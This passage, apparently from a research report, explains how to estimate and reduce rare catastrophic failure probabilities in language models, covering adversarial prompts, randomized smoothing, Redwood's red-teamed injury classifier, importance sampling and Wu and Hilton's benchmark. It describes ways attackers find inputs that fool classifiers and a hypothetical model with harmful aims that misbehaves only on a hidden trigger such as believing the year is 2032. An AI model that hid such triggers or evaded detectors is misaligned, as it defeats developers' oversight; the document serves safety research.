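Language has too many possible inputs for the condition to be practical. Suppose prompts are 20 tokens long and drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, close to the 48,262 in the models that Wu and Hilton tested. There are 50,000²⁰ such prompts, so each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, and p(D) would have to be below that. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, it would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. If the model is randomised and the claim is that no 20-token prompt fails more than one time in a thousand, p(D) has to be at most about 10⁻⁹⁷.

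When every prompt is equally likely and the model is deterministic, p(D) is the number of failing prompts divided by the number of prompts. A value below 10⁻⁹⁴ then means that no prompt fails. But an estimate of 10⁻⁹⁵ that might be wrong by a factor of 100 is consistent with as many as ten failing prompts, so the developer would need something much closer to a proof to show that there are none.

### Whether every rare behaviour has a prompt

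A small p(D) usually cannot rule out a prompt that reliably causes failure. If the model is deterministic, a nonzero p(D) guarantees that such a prompt exists, because an input that causes failure once always causes it. If the model is randomised, the failure might be improbable on every input, but Wolf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt makes the rare behaviour likely.

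They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture, with a small weight α on an ill-behaved component and the rest on a well-behaved one. The model continues a prompt according to whichever component the prompt suggests. By Bayes' rule, a prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by the ratio of the prompt's probabilities under the two components. If suitable text favours the ill-behaved component by β nats per sentence, its odds grow by a factor of e^β with each sentence. The initial disadvantage of 1/α is gone after about

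ln(1/α) / β

sentences. Their theorem adds a few terms to this length, depending on how closely the model's behaviour has to match that of the ill-behaved component.

The required prompt length depends on α, the weight of the ill-behaved component, only through its logarithm. At 20 nats per sentence, about one sentence offsets a weight of 10⁻⁹ and about eleven offset a weight of 10⁻⁹⁴, so making the component 10⁸⁵ times less likely adds only about ten sentences to the prompt. If the developer samples several answers and keeps the best-behaved, the required length also increases only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Fixed safety instructions at the start of a conversation are more effective because the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instructions.

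Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 models were broadly consistent with the theory, and the chat model stopped behaving well within a few sentences. The estimated β was about five times larger after safety training than before. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would make it easier for a prompt to single out.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the ill-behaved component behaves badly after every prompt, and that text sampled from it keeps favouring it over the well-behaved component, however long the text becomes. The earlier example was a model that fails one time in a million on every input, with failures independent of one another. A component that always fails would give a run of n failures a probability of 1, while the model gives it 10⁻⁶ⁿ. The component's weight in the mixture could then be at most 10⁻⁶ⁿ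 for every n, so it must be zero. The theorem therefore does not apply to this model, and no prompt raises its failure rate above one in a million.

Whether a prompt can bring out a rare failure depends on whether the failure belongs to a lasting pattern of behaviour or is an isolated error. A failure probability of one in a million is compatible with both. The evidence that real models contain such lasting patterns is indirect. Nobody can extract the components from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins. They also note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model whose α is small enough.

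### Noise that the developer adds

A small average failure probability does give a strong worst-case claim in one well-known setting, randomized smoothing, where the developer adds random noise to every input after the attacker has chosen it. The attacker then controls only the centre of a distribution, so an average over the noise describes the risk for each input the attacker could choose.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked with image classifiers. They treat an image as a list of numbers and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original classifier gives most often to the noisy copies. Suppose the original classifier is wrong with probability p on noisy copies of an image, and an attacker then alters the image by a total distance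 d, measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. The probability of error on noisy copies of the altered image is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof looks for the set of failing images that would help the attacker most. The density ratio between the noise after and before the alteration depends only on position along the direction of the alteration, and it increases steadily in that direction. Among all sets with probability p before the alteration, the one that gains most is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary on the far side. For p = 10⁻⁹, this boundary lies about 6σ from the original image. An alteration of size d brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by d, which gives the formula. For p = 10⁻⁹ the limits are:

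| Size of alteration | Largest possible failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 3 in 10 million |
| 2σ | 3 in 100,000 |
| 3σ | 0.14 per cent |
| 4σ | 2.3 per cent |
| 6σ | 50 per cent |

The density ratio between the two noise distributions has no maximum, so the bound r × p(D) sets no limit here. At 3σ, the chi-squared bound gives 0.28 per cent, and the Kullback–Leibler bound, with a divergence of 4.5 nats, gives 25 per cent. The exact limit is lower than both because it uses the known form of the change, while the other two bounds use only a single number to summarise it.

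Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier and prove that nobody can certify a larger region without further assumptions. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, their method certified correct answers for 49 per cent of images against any alteration of size 0.5. The same smoothed classifier was right on 67 per cent of unaltered images. Alterations of size 3 needed more noise, and the figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent. An alteration of size 1 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

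These certificates come from ordinary sampling, and lowering the bound on the failure probability extends them only slowly. By the rule of three, 100,000 noisy copies with no failures support a failure probability of at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, which keeps the worst-case failure probability below one half for alterations up to about 4σ. Supporting a bound of 10⁻⁹ would take 30,000 times as many copies and extend the distance only to 6σ.

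Text has no direct equivalent of making pixels slightly brighter. Adding Gaussian noise to a sentence does not produce another sentence, and two prompts with the same meaning may have no words in common. A developer could use other kinds of noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several extensions of smoothing to regions of different shapes and a line of negative results about the method.

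A simple calculation shows the difficulty for text. Suppose the developer gives each token a one-half chance of being swapped for one chosen at random from 50,000, and the model's failure probability on a given prompt is 10⁻⁹ under this noise. The same search for the most favourable failing set limits the failure probability to 0.005 per cent after the attacker changes one token, 25 per cent after two and 50 per cent after three. The noise also corrupts about half the tokens in every legitimate request. And the attacker can write an entirely new prompt instead of altering a harmless one.

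### Attackers with limited means

Many attackers fall between ordinary users and an attacker who can find the worst input, and r can be calculated for some of them. Suppose an attacker draws n inputs from D and submits the one that looks most promising. An input x can be submitted only if it is drawn, and the probability of drawing it at least once is at most n × D(x). The density ratio r is therefore at most n, however the attacker chooses. If the attacker draws a million inputs and p(D) is 10⁻⁹, the submitted input causes a failure with probability at most 0.1 per cent.

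The bound is much weaker against an attacker who writes part of the input. If the attacker fixes one token of the uniform 20-token prompts and the rest remain random, the ratio is 50,000, so an estimate of 10⁻⁹ limits p(D*) to 0.005 per cent. Fixing two tokens raises the ratio to 2.5 billion. The bound then exceeds 1, so the estimate no longer limits p(D*).

A developer who knows the attacker's search method does not need a density ratio. The Alignment Research Center's idea of treating a red team as a distribution also applies to an attack program, because the program's output depends on its random choices. The developer can use the distribution of those outputs as the specified distribution and estimate the probability that a run succeeds. If that probability is 10⁻⁹, the probability that at least one of a million runs succeeds is at most 0.1 per cent.

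Such an estimate supports a claim about one search program with one budget. A search that runs ten times as long has a different output distribution, and so does a new search method. Wu and Hilton note that adversarial training against one method generally gives only weak protection against others. The estimate is therefore most useful when the developer has reason to think attackers will rely on a known tool, for example because better tools need more computing power or expertise than the attackers have.

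The risk also depends on what an attacker learns from each attempt. If the model is deterministic and the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, every failure gives the same feedback, so until the first success the attack is equivalent to working through a fixed list of inputs. Real attackers usually learn more, for example from a partly helpful answer or the wording of a refusal. Those with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make the wanted output more likely. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search algorithm that Wu and Hilton adapted for one of their estimators, works this way.

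A developer can make failing inputs harder to find by limiting the number of queries or keeping the weights secret. But someone who already knows a failing input, perhaps because another user has published it, needs only one query, so neither measure helps against them.

### Choosing a deliberately wide distribution

Nobody can calculate r for a D modelled on ordinary use, so another approach is to choose a wide D. Wu and Hilton would make it wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment.

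Under the density-ratio bound, a developer who can describe the possible deployment distributions loses little by including them all in D. Suppose the developer writes down 1,000 guesses at the distribution of real inputs and defines D as an equal mixture of them. If the true deployment distribution is one of the guesses, or any blend of them, then the density ratio r is at most 1,000. An estimated probability of 10⁻⁹ on D then implies a probability of at most one in a million in deployment. Adding more guesses raises this limit only in proportion to their number.

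It is hard to construct a distribution that includes possibilities nobody can describe. The Alignment Research Center has two rough ideas for doing so. One is to add noise to the training inputs, which in the limit gives a uniform distribution over all possible inputs. This includes every failing input, but most of its inputs are unrealistic, and the failures found there may be only a small part of those that matter in practice. The other idea is to define the distribution using red-team tools, such as AI systems that modify training inputs or write new ones.

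With uniform 20-token prompts, a request that makes up one in a million real queries has a density ratio of about 10⁸⁸, so the estimate can serve only as a warning that failures exist. Wu and Hilton point out that using it this way requires a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident. Otherwise, harmless nonsense in response to random text could contribute more to the estimate than the failures the developer is looking for.

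After the exchange about adversarial distributions, another listener at Hilton's talk asked how anyone would find a distribution containing the trigger, when the trigger may be something nobody would predict. Hilton gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when it believes the year is 2032. A red team could show it invented newspaper articles from that year, but the model might notice a detail that looks wrong, such as the name of the president. The red team could instead choose the name at random, along with any other details it doesn't know. If the team randomises enough, some article in the distribution may convince the model, even though nobody knows which one.

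Suppose the model checks three details and fails whenever all three are right. If D chooses each detail independently at random and gets it right one time in a thousand, then p(D) is 10⁻⁹. In the real 2032, all three details are right in newspapers, so the model fails every time it reads one. The density ratio on the failing inputs is a billion, and a seemingly negligible failure probability on D corresponds to certain failure in deployment.

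The example only partly answers the listener, because the red team has to know which details to randomise. Hilton also suggested that the developer could adjust the distribution and the estimate together, looking for distributions on which the estimated probability is high. His other suggestion was to use a distribution that nobody can sample from, such as the set of inputs that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros. A hash function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so a red team can define this set exactly even though it may be unable to produce a single input from it. An estimator that does not rely on samples might still be able to use the definition.

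The Alignment Research Center accepts that these measures would not catch every case. A model with harmful aims might have information about a particular input it will receive later, one that the red team doesn't know about and can't construct. The Center hopes eventually to include the model's information about future inputs in the estimate, so that the developer knows as much about the deployment distribution as the model does.

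## What does adversarial training show when the search stops finding failures?

Adversarial training usually ends when the red team finds no more failures, or finds them too slowly to justify continuing. Suppose the team finds failures at random times, m hours apart on average. The chance of searching for T hours without finding one is then e^(−T/m). By the same reasoning as the rule of three, T hours without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that m is at least T/3. For example, 3,000 hours without a failure would support an average of at least 1,000 hours per failure.

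That figure holds for one red team with one set of tools. A developer can turn it into a claim about failure rates by treating the red team's inputs as the specified distribution, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary inputs cause failures. Redwood Research measured both quantities in 2022, in an experiment where the search never came close to running out of failures.

### Redwood's story filter

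Ziegler and colleagues gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write the next one, which was not allowed to introduce a physical injury to any character. They adversarially trained a second model, with 304 million parameters, rather than the generator. This second model classified proposed sentences as injurious or safe, and the system drew sentences from the generator until the classifier accepted one. A failure was an injurious sentence that the classifier accepted. Paid contractors acted as the catastrophe detector because no program could reliably decide what counts as an injury.

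The baseline classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled story snippets, about 10 per cent of them injurious. Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score, and could submit any they believed were injurious that scored below 0.05. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful snippets, and the researchers kept those the classifier still accepted.

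For the third round, the researchers built a rewriting tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The contractor looked for replacements that fooled the classifier but kept the injury. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training snippets. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier, removing enough ordinary snippets to keep the total the same.

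They also made the filter very strict. In the final tests, it accepted a sentence only if the score was below about 0.002. This meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless sentences, but people who compared the filtered stories with unfiltered ones rated them about equally good. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this strictness. The effect of the adversarial training itself appears in a comparison of the first and last classifiers:

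| Measure | Baseline | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious sentences missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after training, with or without the tool, but the miss rate on ordinary text did not change. The two intermediate classifiers missed three and two.

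### Why the two measures moved separately

Part of the explanation is statistical. The 100,033 new snippets yielded 2,447 injurious sentences, and two misses among them are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent. Even a classifier that missed none could not have been distinguished from the baseline. Detecting a halving of the miss rate would have required tens of thousands of injurious sentences, and finding that many would have meant labelling around a million snippets or more.

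The two measures might also be expected to differ because the ordinary miss rate averages over what the generator tends to write, whereas the contractors looked for odd phrasings that it might almost never produce. Removing those phrasings makes an attacker's work harder but barely changes the average. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler said the team had hoped for a much lower failure rate on ordinary inputs, but that in hindsight the lack of improvement was not very surprising.

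The failure rate of the whole system also differs from the classifier's miss rate, because it depends on how often the generator produces injurious sentences, which varies by prompt. Suppose the classifier misses one injurious sentence in 1,000 and accepts three quarters of harmless ones. If 2.4 per cent of the generator's sentences for a prompt are injurious, the accepted sentence will be injurious about 0.003 per cent of the time. If the prompt is a fight scene and 90 per cent of the sentences are injurious, the figure is 1.2 per cent. Ziegler told Filan that the team noticed this after labelling the test set. They reweighted the labels to match what each filter would have accepted, so they could use one labelled set for all four classifiers.

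The time to find a failure depends just as much on who is searching. Contractors attacking the later classifiers mostly found borderline cases. One of the worst in a small sample only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the same tool with their own tactics, they found failures with direct injuries. The doubling from 13 to 26 minutes is therefore a result for these contractors, and a different group might have found serious failures sooner.

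Training did give some protection against attacks the classifier was not trained on. Classifiers trained only on the handwritten and paraphrased snippets resisted the rewriting tool better than the baseline did. However, these attacks are similar, since all of them started from contractors' ideas about how to disguise an injury. Wu and Hilton rely on work from 2019 and 2024 for their view that protection transfers only weakly between search methods. That view may not hold for current models, but Redwood's result is too narrow to count against it.

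### Testing again after training

Suppose a tester draws a million inputs from D and finds ten failures, for an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁵. The developer trains on those ten failures, runs the same million inputs again, and finds none. The developer would be wrong to apply the rule of three and claim a failure probability below 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The rule requires the tester's draw of inputs and the developer's choice of model to be independent. Training on the failures breaks this condition. In the extreme case, the model memorises safe answers to the ten inputs it failed on and otherwise stays the same. If D produces each of those inputs with probability 10⁻³⁰, training has lowered p(D) by only 10⁻²⁹, yet the model now passes the whole test.

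The original result is still a valid estimate for the model before adversarial training. For the trained model, the developer needs new draws from D that were not used in training. If none of n new draws is a failure, they support a bound of 3/n. If some are failures and the developer trains on those too, the next version needs another new set.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad model will pass, even when every test set is new. A model whose failure probability is exactly at the bound has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a developer trains and tests up to 20 such versions and releases the first one to pass, the chance that some version passes is 64 per cent. The developer can correct for this by allowing each test only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing a bad model, which keeps the total for 20 tests below 5 per cent. Each test then needs about 6/p inputs with no failures,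 instead of the 3/p needed for a single test. This doubling is manageable when sampling takes little compute, but for very small p even 3/p runs were already impractical.

Failures collected by a red team are also biased because the red team chose them for fooling one particular model. Redwood's tool accepted a snippet only if the targeted classifier got it wrong, so that classifier's miss rate on its own set was 100 per cent by construction. Later classifiers did better on the sets aimed at earlier ones, but neither result estimates a failure rate on a distribution fixed beforehand. To compare a red team's success before and after training, the developer has to let it make new attacks on both versions and count every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones.

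### Failure types that nobody has found

A developer who intends to train away every failure found so far can, under certain conditions, use the **Good–Turing estimate** to gauge how much failure probability will be left. I. J. Good published it in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, as a way to estimate how common unseen species are from a sample of animals.

Suppose a red team submits N = 10⁶ inputs, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the developer sorts the failures into types, such as requests disguised as fiction or requests in cipher. If 12 types appeared exactly once, the estimated total probability of all the types that never appeared is

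12 / 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

To see why, let type i have probability pᵢ on each draw. It stays unseen for N draws with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, so the expected probability of the unseen types is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

The chance that type i appears exactly once is N pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding these up over all types and dividing by N gives

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹,

which is almost the same quantity when N is large. Put less formally, a type that appeared once would have been unseen without that one input, so the share of such inputs indicates how often the next input will reveal something new.

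The estimate can be much lower than the overall failure rate. If the million inputs produced 5,000 failures of 300 types, the red team's failure rate before training is 0.5 per cent. If training removes all 300 types and changes nothing else, the remaining rate on the red team's distribution should be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 12 failures per million inputs. The developer can check this by running a fresh million inputs from that distribution. A count of 200 would mean that at least one of the conditions had failed.

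Retraining can break these conditions by fixing only the particular inputs found and leaving other failures of the same type. The calculation assumes that training on those inputs will fix the whole type, so the estimate depends on how types are defined. If the developer groups failures too broadly, few types appear only once and the estimate is too low. If training only memorises the examples, every distinct input is its own type, and the estimate rises to nearly the original failure rate. Nobody knows before training how far a fix will generalise.

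Retraining may also create failures that did not exist before. In Redwood's results, snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that most of its weaknesses were already present in those earlier versions. But the classifier was small and had a narrow task, and a general-purpose model has many more behaviours that training could disturb.

The red team's distribution may also change. People adapt when their usual tricks stop working, and some of their new tricts would never have appeared under the old distribution, however long the developer kept sampling. A red team's inputs are also usually not independent. Suppose each contractor tries every new trick 50 times. A trick that works then tends to appear 50 times or not at all, so almost no type appears exactly once and the estimate is close to zero, even if many tricks remain untried. The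 developer would do better to treat the million inputs as 20,000 batches and count the types that appeared in only one batch.

Even if all the conditions hold, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ is a probability under the red team's distribution. Converting it to a probability in deployment requires the density ratio between the two distributions, which is as hard to know here as for any other specified distribution.

### Lowering an estimate by gradient descent

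The methods described so far measure failure after training. A developer could also train the model directly to lower the estimated failure probability. Whether this improves on adversarial training depends on where the estimate comes from.

Take importance sampling first, in which a search draws inputs from a distribution Q where failures are more common and reweights them to recover the probability under D. Let θ stand for the model's weights and q(x; θ) for its probability of failure on input x. With N inputs from the search, the estimate is

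(1/N) × Σ v(xᵢ) q(xᵢ; θ), where v(x) = D(x)/Q(x).

Gradient descent calculates how the estimate would change with each weight, then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. With the search results held fixed, the gradient is

(1/N) × Σ v(xᵢ) ∇q(xᵢ; θ).

The failure probability q(x; θ) is the sum of P(y | x; θ) over all harmful outputs y. Since the gradient of a probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

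∇q(x; θ) = Σ P(y | x; θ) ∇ ln P(y | x; θ), summed over harmful outputs y.

No one can list every harmful output, so the developer samples outputs from the model. Each harmful sample contributes v(x) ∇ ln P(y | x; θ) to the gradient, and each harmless sample contributes nothing. Gradient descent therefore makes the harmful outputs the search found less likely. This is adversarial training with each failure weighted by v(x), which is why Wu and Hilton regard this use of importance sampling as essentially the existing method. For a deterministic model, where q jumps between 0 and 1, the developer would need a smooth substitute, such as the score the model gives the harmful output.

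Suppose a search is equally likely to produce two failing inputs, but D produces one with probability 10⁻⁹ and the other with probability 10⁻²⁰. Plain adversarial training counts both the same. If the developer instead trains the model to lower the estimated failure probability, the weights make the more common input count 10¹¹ times as much, and training practically ignores the rarer one. That is appropriate for supporting a claim about the failure rate on D, but not for defending against someone who already knows the rarer input.

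If no sampled input produces a harmful output, every term in the probability estimate is zero, and so is the gradient. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in measurement, where importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. A developer who trains with this kind of estimate therefore runs out of training signal at the same point as the red team.

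When the search stops finding failures, training could continue by lowering an estimate that doesn't require any. In a simplified version of one of Wu and Hilton's baselines, the developer records a margin for each sampled input, which is the score of a harmful token minus the highest score among the other tokens. The model emits the harmful token when the margin is above zero. Suppose that over 10,000 inputs the margin averages −6 with a standard deviation of 1. No input comes near a failure, but a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹ that the margin is above zero. Training that lowers the average margin to −7 would reduce the estimate to about 10⁻¹², and all 10,000 harmless runs would contribute to the gradient.

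Wu and Hilton point to latent adversarial training as another method that depends less on failing inputs. The adversary alters the model's internal activations directly, without having to find a text that would produce them. This can work when searching over texts is hard, though no real input may cause the altered activations.

### Optimising the distribution as well

Even if the estimate is low on one distribution, the red team can look for another where it is higher. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme that includes this search. One optimiser adjusts D to raise the probability that the catastrophe detector flags the model's output, while another adjusts the model to lower that probability. The first optimiser acts as a red team, except that it submits a whole distribution and receives an estimated probability in return. It can therefore make progress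 without ever producing a failing input.

An adversary with an accurate estimator can find a failure far faster than one who guesses at random. The model in the earlier example fails only when three details of an invented newspaper article are all right, and each detail has 1,000 possibilities. Someone guessing at random needs about a billion articles to see one failure. With the estimator, the adversary can drop half of the possibilities for one detail and check the new estimate, which doubles if the right possibility is still included and falls to zero if it isn't. Ten halvings identify each detail, so about 30 estimates are enough to find the article.

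This depends on the estimator being accurate on every distribution the adversary tries, including very narrow ones. Wu and Hilton show that this is too much to expect for a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number. Treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the probability of any particular value, about 10⁻⁷⁷. But the estimate stays the same when the adversary halves the set of inputs, so the adversary can't use it to find an input that produces that value. If failures depended on such a value, the developer would have to train on the estimate without seeing an example of a failure.

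The Alignment Research Center presents the scheme as a starting point and names two main obstacles. A model more capable than the detector could learn to produce harmful outputs that the detector misses. Also, when failures are rare, sampling is far too slow to calculate their probability. Most of the Center's research addresses this second obstacle.

### A probability to cite and a number to push down

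A developer can use an estimated failure probability as evidence, for example by citing it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Or the developer can use it only as a training signal, a number that training is supposed to reduce. The estimator needs different properties for each purpose.

For the estimate to count as evidence of safety, it has to be accurate in absolute terms, and the input distribution D has to resemble real use. Both conditions are hard to meet. For example, if a model fails only on messages that combine a rare dialect with a rare medical question, its failure rate in use depends on how often users combine the two. An estimator may be unable to infer this from the model's weights.

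An estimate can be wrong by a large factor and still be useful for training. If an estimator always returns a thousandth of the true probability, its output is too low to cite, but reducing the estimate tenfold still reduces the true probability tenfold. The input distribution D can also be any distribution on which the adversary has raised the estimate, even one that doesn't resemble deployment, as long as the changes that lower the estimate there also remove failures elsewhere.

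Training on an imperfect estimate may favor models whose failure probability is underestimated. Suppose 1,000 versions of a model all have a true failure probability of one in a million, and the estimator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. For any single version, the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. But if the developer picks the version with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about 6 in 10 billion, too low by a factor of about 1,700.

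If the versions' true probabilities vary as widely as the errors, the version with the lowest estimate will typically have an estimate of about 3 in 100 billion and a true probability of about 5 in a billion. That version is about 200 times less likely to fail than a typical one, so the estimator has helped. But the estimator has also become a worse source of evidence, because its estimate for that version is about 200 times too low. The worry is therefore justified for a developer who wants to cite the estimate after training on it, though the training may still have been useful.

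Gradient descent can distort the estimate much more than choosing among 1,000 versions does, because it can keep exploiting the same error. In the example with margins, suppose that one input in a million contains a phrase that raises the margin to +5. A sample of 10,000 inputs will miss the phrase 99 per cent of the time, and the bell curve will then give an estimate of 10⁻⁹ when the true probability is 10⁻⁶. If training lowers the margin on ordinary inputs but doesn't change the response to the phrase, the estimate falls to 10⁻¹² while the true probability stays at 10⁻⁶, so the error grows from a factor of a thousand to a factor of a million.

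Wu and Hilton's measurements cannot show how serious this is in practice, because nobody had trained their models to lower the estimates. Estimates that are accurate for such models may not be accurate for a model that has been trained to lower them.

The Center's tentative answer is to build an estimator that deduces its estimates from an explanation of the model's structure. It conjectures that for any training process, a process that needs similar compute can produce an adequate explanation. If this held even for training that lowers the estimate itself, the estimates would stay accurate as the model changed. But the conjecture is unproven, and it concerns only average accuracy over the random choices in training. The Center would also have to resolve a circularity, because training would depend on explanations that themselves depend on the training process. Even a better estimator would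 not correct the catastrophe detector's mistakes.

Until someone resolves these problems, a developer who trains on one estimate can keep a second estimator out of training and use it as a check. This works only if the developer doesn't then train until the second estimate is also low, and it works best if the two methods make unrelated errors. Fresh random samples are another check. In the example with the phrase, a billion new inputs would produce about 1,000 failures, which would show that the estimate of 10⁻¹² was far too low. But if they produced none, they would support a bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁹, and any claim of a lower probability would still depend on the estimator.

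## How accurately can search and extrapolation estimate a probability too small to sample?

One way to estimate a very low probability is to search for failures and then correct for the bias the search introduces. Another is to measure how close ordinary inputs come to failing and extrapolate. Researchers have tested both methods on failures common enough to measure by directly sampling inputs.

### Importance sampling

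Recall that importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q on which failures are more common, and gives each a weight of D(x)/Q(x). This recovers the original probability because

p(D) = Σ D(x) q(x) = Σ Q(x) × [D(x)/Q(x)] × q(x).

The last expression is an average over inputs drawn from Q, so for a deterministic model the estimate is the total weight of the failing inputs among N draws, divided by N. If Q can produce every failing input that D can, this estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p(D).

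Suppose a model fails whenever an input contains two particular words. One appears in one input in 10,000 and the other, independently, in one in 100,000, so p(D) is 10⁻⁹. The tester suspects these words and builds Q by making each appear half the time, with the rest of the input drawn as before. A quarter of the inputs from Q then contain both words, and each of these has a weight of 10⁻⁹/0.25, or 4 × 10⁻⁹. Out of 1,000 draws, about 250 fail, which gives

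250 × 4 × 10⁻⁹ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁹.

The standard error is about 5.5 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 300 billion draws to be as precise.

Now suppose the model also fails on every input in a certain file format, which makes up one input in a million, so the true failure probability is about 10⁻⁶. Q produces this format no more often than D does, so 999 times in 1,000 the sample doesn't include it. In that case, the tester sees the same 250 failures and reports the same 10⁻⁹ with the same standard error, although the estimate is a thousand times too low. The standard error is calculated from the failures in the sample, so it doesn't account for failures that the search missed.

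The estimate is still unbiased, because occasional enormous overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but that is little help to a tester who runs the search once. About one run in 4,000 includes an input in the file format that has neither of the two words. Its weight is about 4, because such inputs are four times rarer under Q than under D, and it alone raises the estimate to 0.4 per cent.

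### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

To measure how much a search misses, researchers need cases where they know the true probability. Wu and Hilton created such cases with three small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, and English and Spanish words. Each input was 21 to 34 tokens long, and the tokens that varied were drawn independently of one another.

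For each model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and recorded how often it output each token. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with a measured probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ (two of the 24 settings had fewer than 256). Each estimator could use about 2¹⁶ model runs (65,536), in which ordinary sampling would produce, on average, less than one occurrence of even the most common target. The measured probabilities, which serve as the true values, are uncertain at the low end because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² runs.

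They tested two search methods. The simpler one keeps the tokens independent but changes how often each appears. At position i, it draws token w with probability proportional to

Dᵢ(w) × exp(sᵢ(w)/T),

where sᵢ(w) estimates how much that token raises the model's score for the target, and T sets how strongly the search favours helpful tokens. The estimate of sᵢ(w) comes from gradients, which indicate how the target's score would change if the token changed. The search draws 256 inputs, updates the scores, and repeats this 256 times.

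This method can miss failures that depend on combinations of tokens, for example when the target's score is high only if the last two tokens are the same. The second method therefore scores whole inputs, with Q(x) proportional to D(x) × exp(S(x)/T), where S(x) is the target's score on input x. Nobody can sample from Q directly, so the search takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step, it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to Q in the long run.

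Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so rare and common targets count equally. It penalises underestimates more heavily, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

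The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The figure in brackets is the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong, calculated from the average squared error of the logarithm, which Wu and Hilton also report.

| Layers in model | Same guess for every target | Independent-token search | Random-walk search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 (13) | 1.37 (4.4) | 1.55 (6.1) |
| 2 | 2.59 (14) | 1.70 (6.0) | 1.65 (5.9) |
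| 4 | 2.62 (14) | 1.92 (7.5) | 1.48 (5.3) |

The independent-token search and the random walk were both more accurate on average than guessing the same number for every target, and more accurate than two estimators that extrapolate from the model's scores or internal activations. The independent-token search became less accurate as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The random walk's accuracy didn't decline with model size, but the three models tested were too small to establish whether it would work on a model thousands of times larger.

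Losses also varied widely around these averages, depending on the distribution. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 for prompts with a simple repeated pattern, but 2.30 for capitalised names from Python code, where always guessing the same number had a loss of 2.49. A developer with a new distribution would not know which result to expect.

These figures are also better than a developer could achieve with the raw estimates. The searches often found no failures and returned zero, for which the loss is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate p̂ with a × p̂ᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to fit the true probabilities of the other targets. A developer who needs the estimator has no true probabilities to fit. The task also favoured search, because every input has a score for the target token that the search can try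 to raise, whereas a harmful plan hundreds of tokens long has no such ready-made score.

### Dividing a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The tester scores a random sample of inputs by how close they come to causing a failure and keeps the highest-scoring tenth. The tester then copies these inputs and alters the copies at random, keeping their scores above the cutoff for that tenth. The highest-scoring tenth of the altered copies start the next step. If the samples were independent, 1,000 per step would estimate the final probability to within about 28 per cent, using 9,000 model runs. Wu and Hilton note that Webb's group used a version of this method on image classifiers.

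Splitting works well when scores rise gradually as inputs get closer to causing a failure. If a model behaves normally until an exact phrase appears, inputs with most of the phrase may score no higher than any others. Splitting then cannot identify which inputs are closer to the failure and, like importance sampling, can miss the failure.

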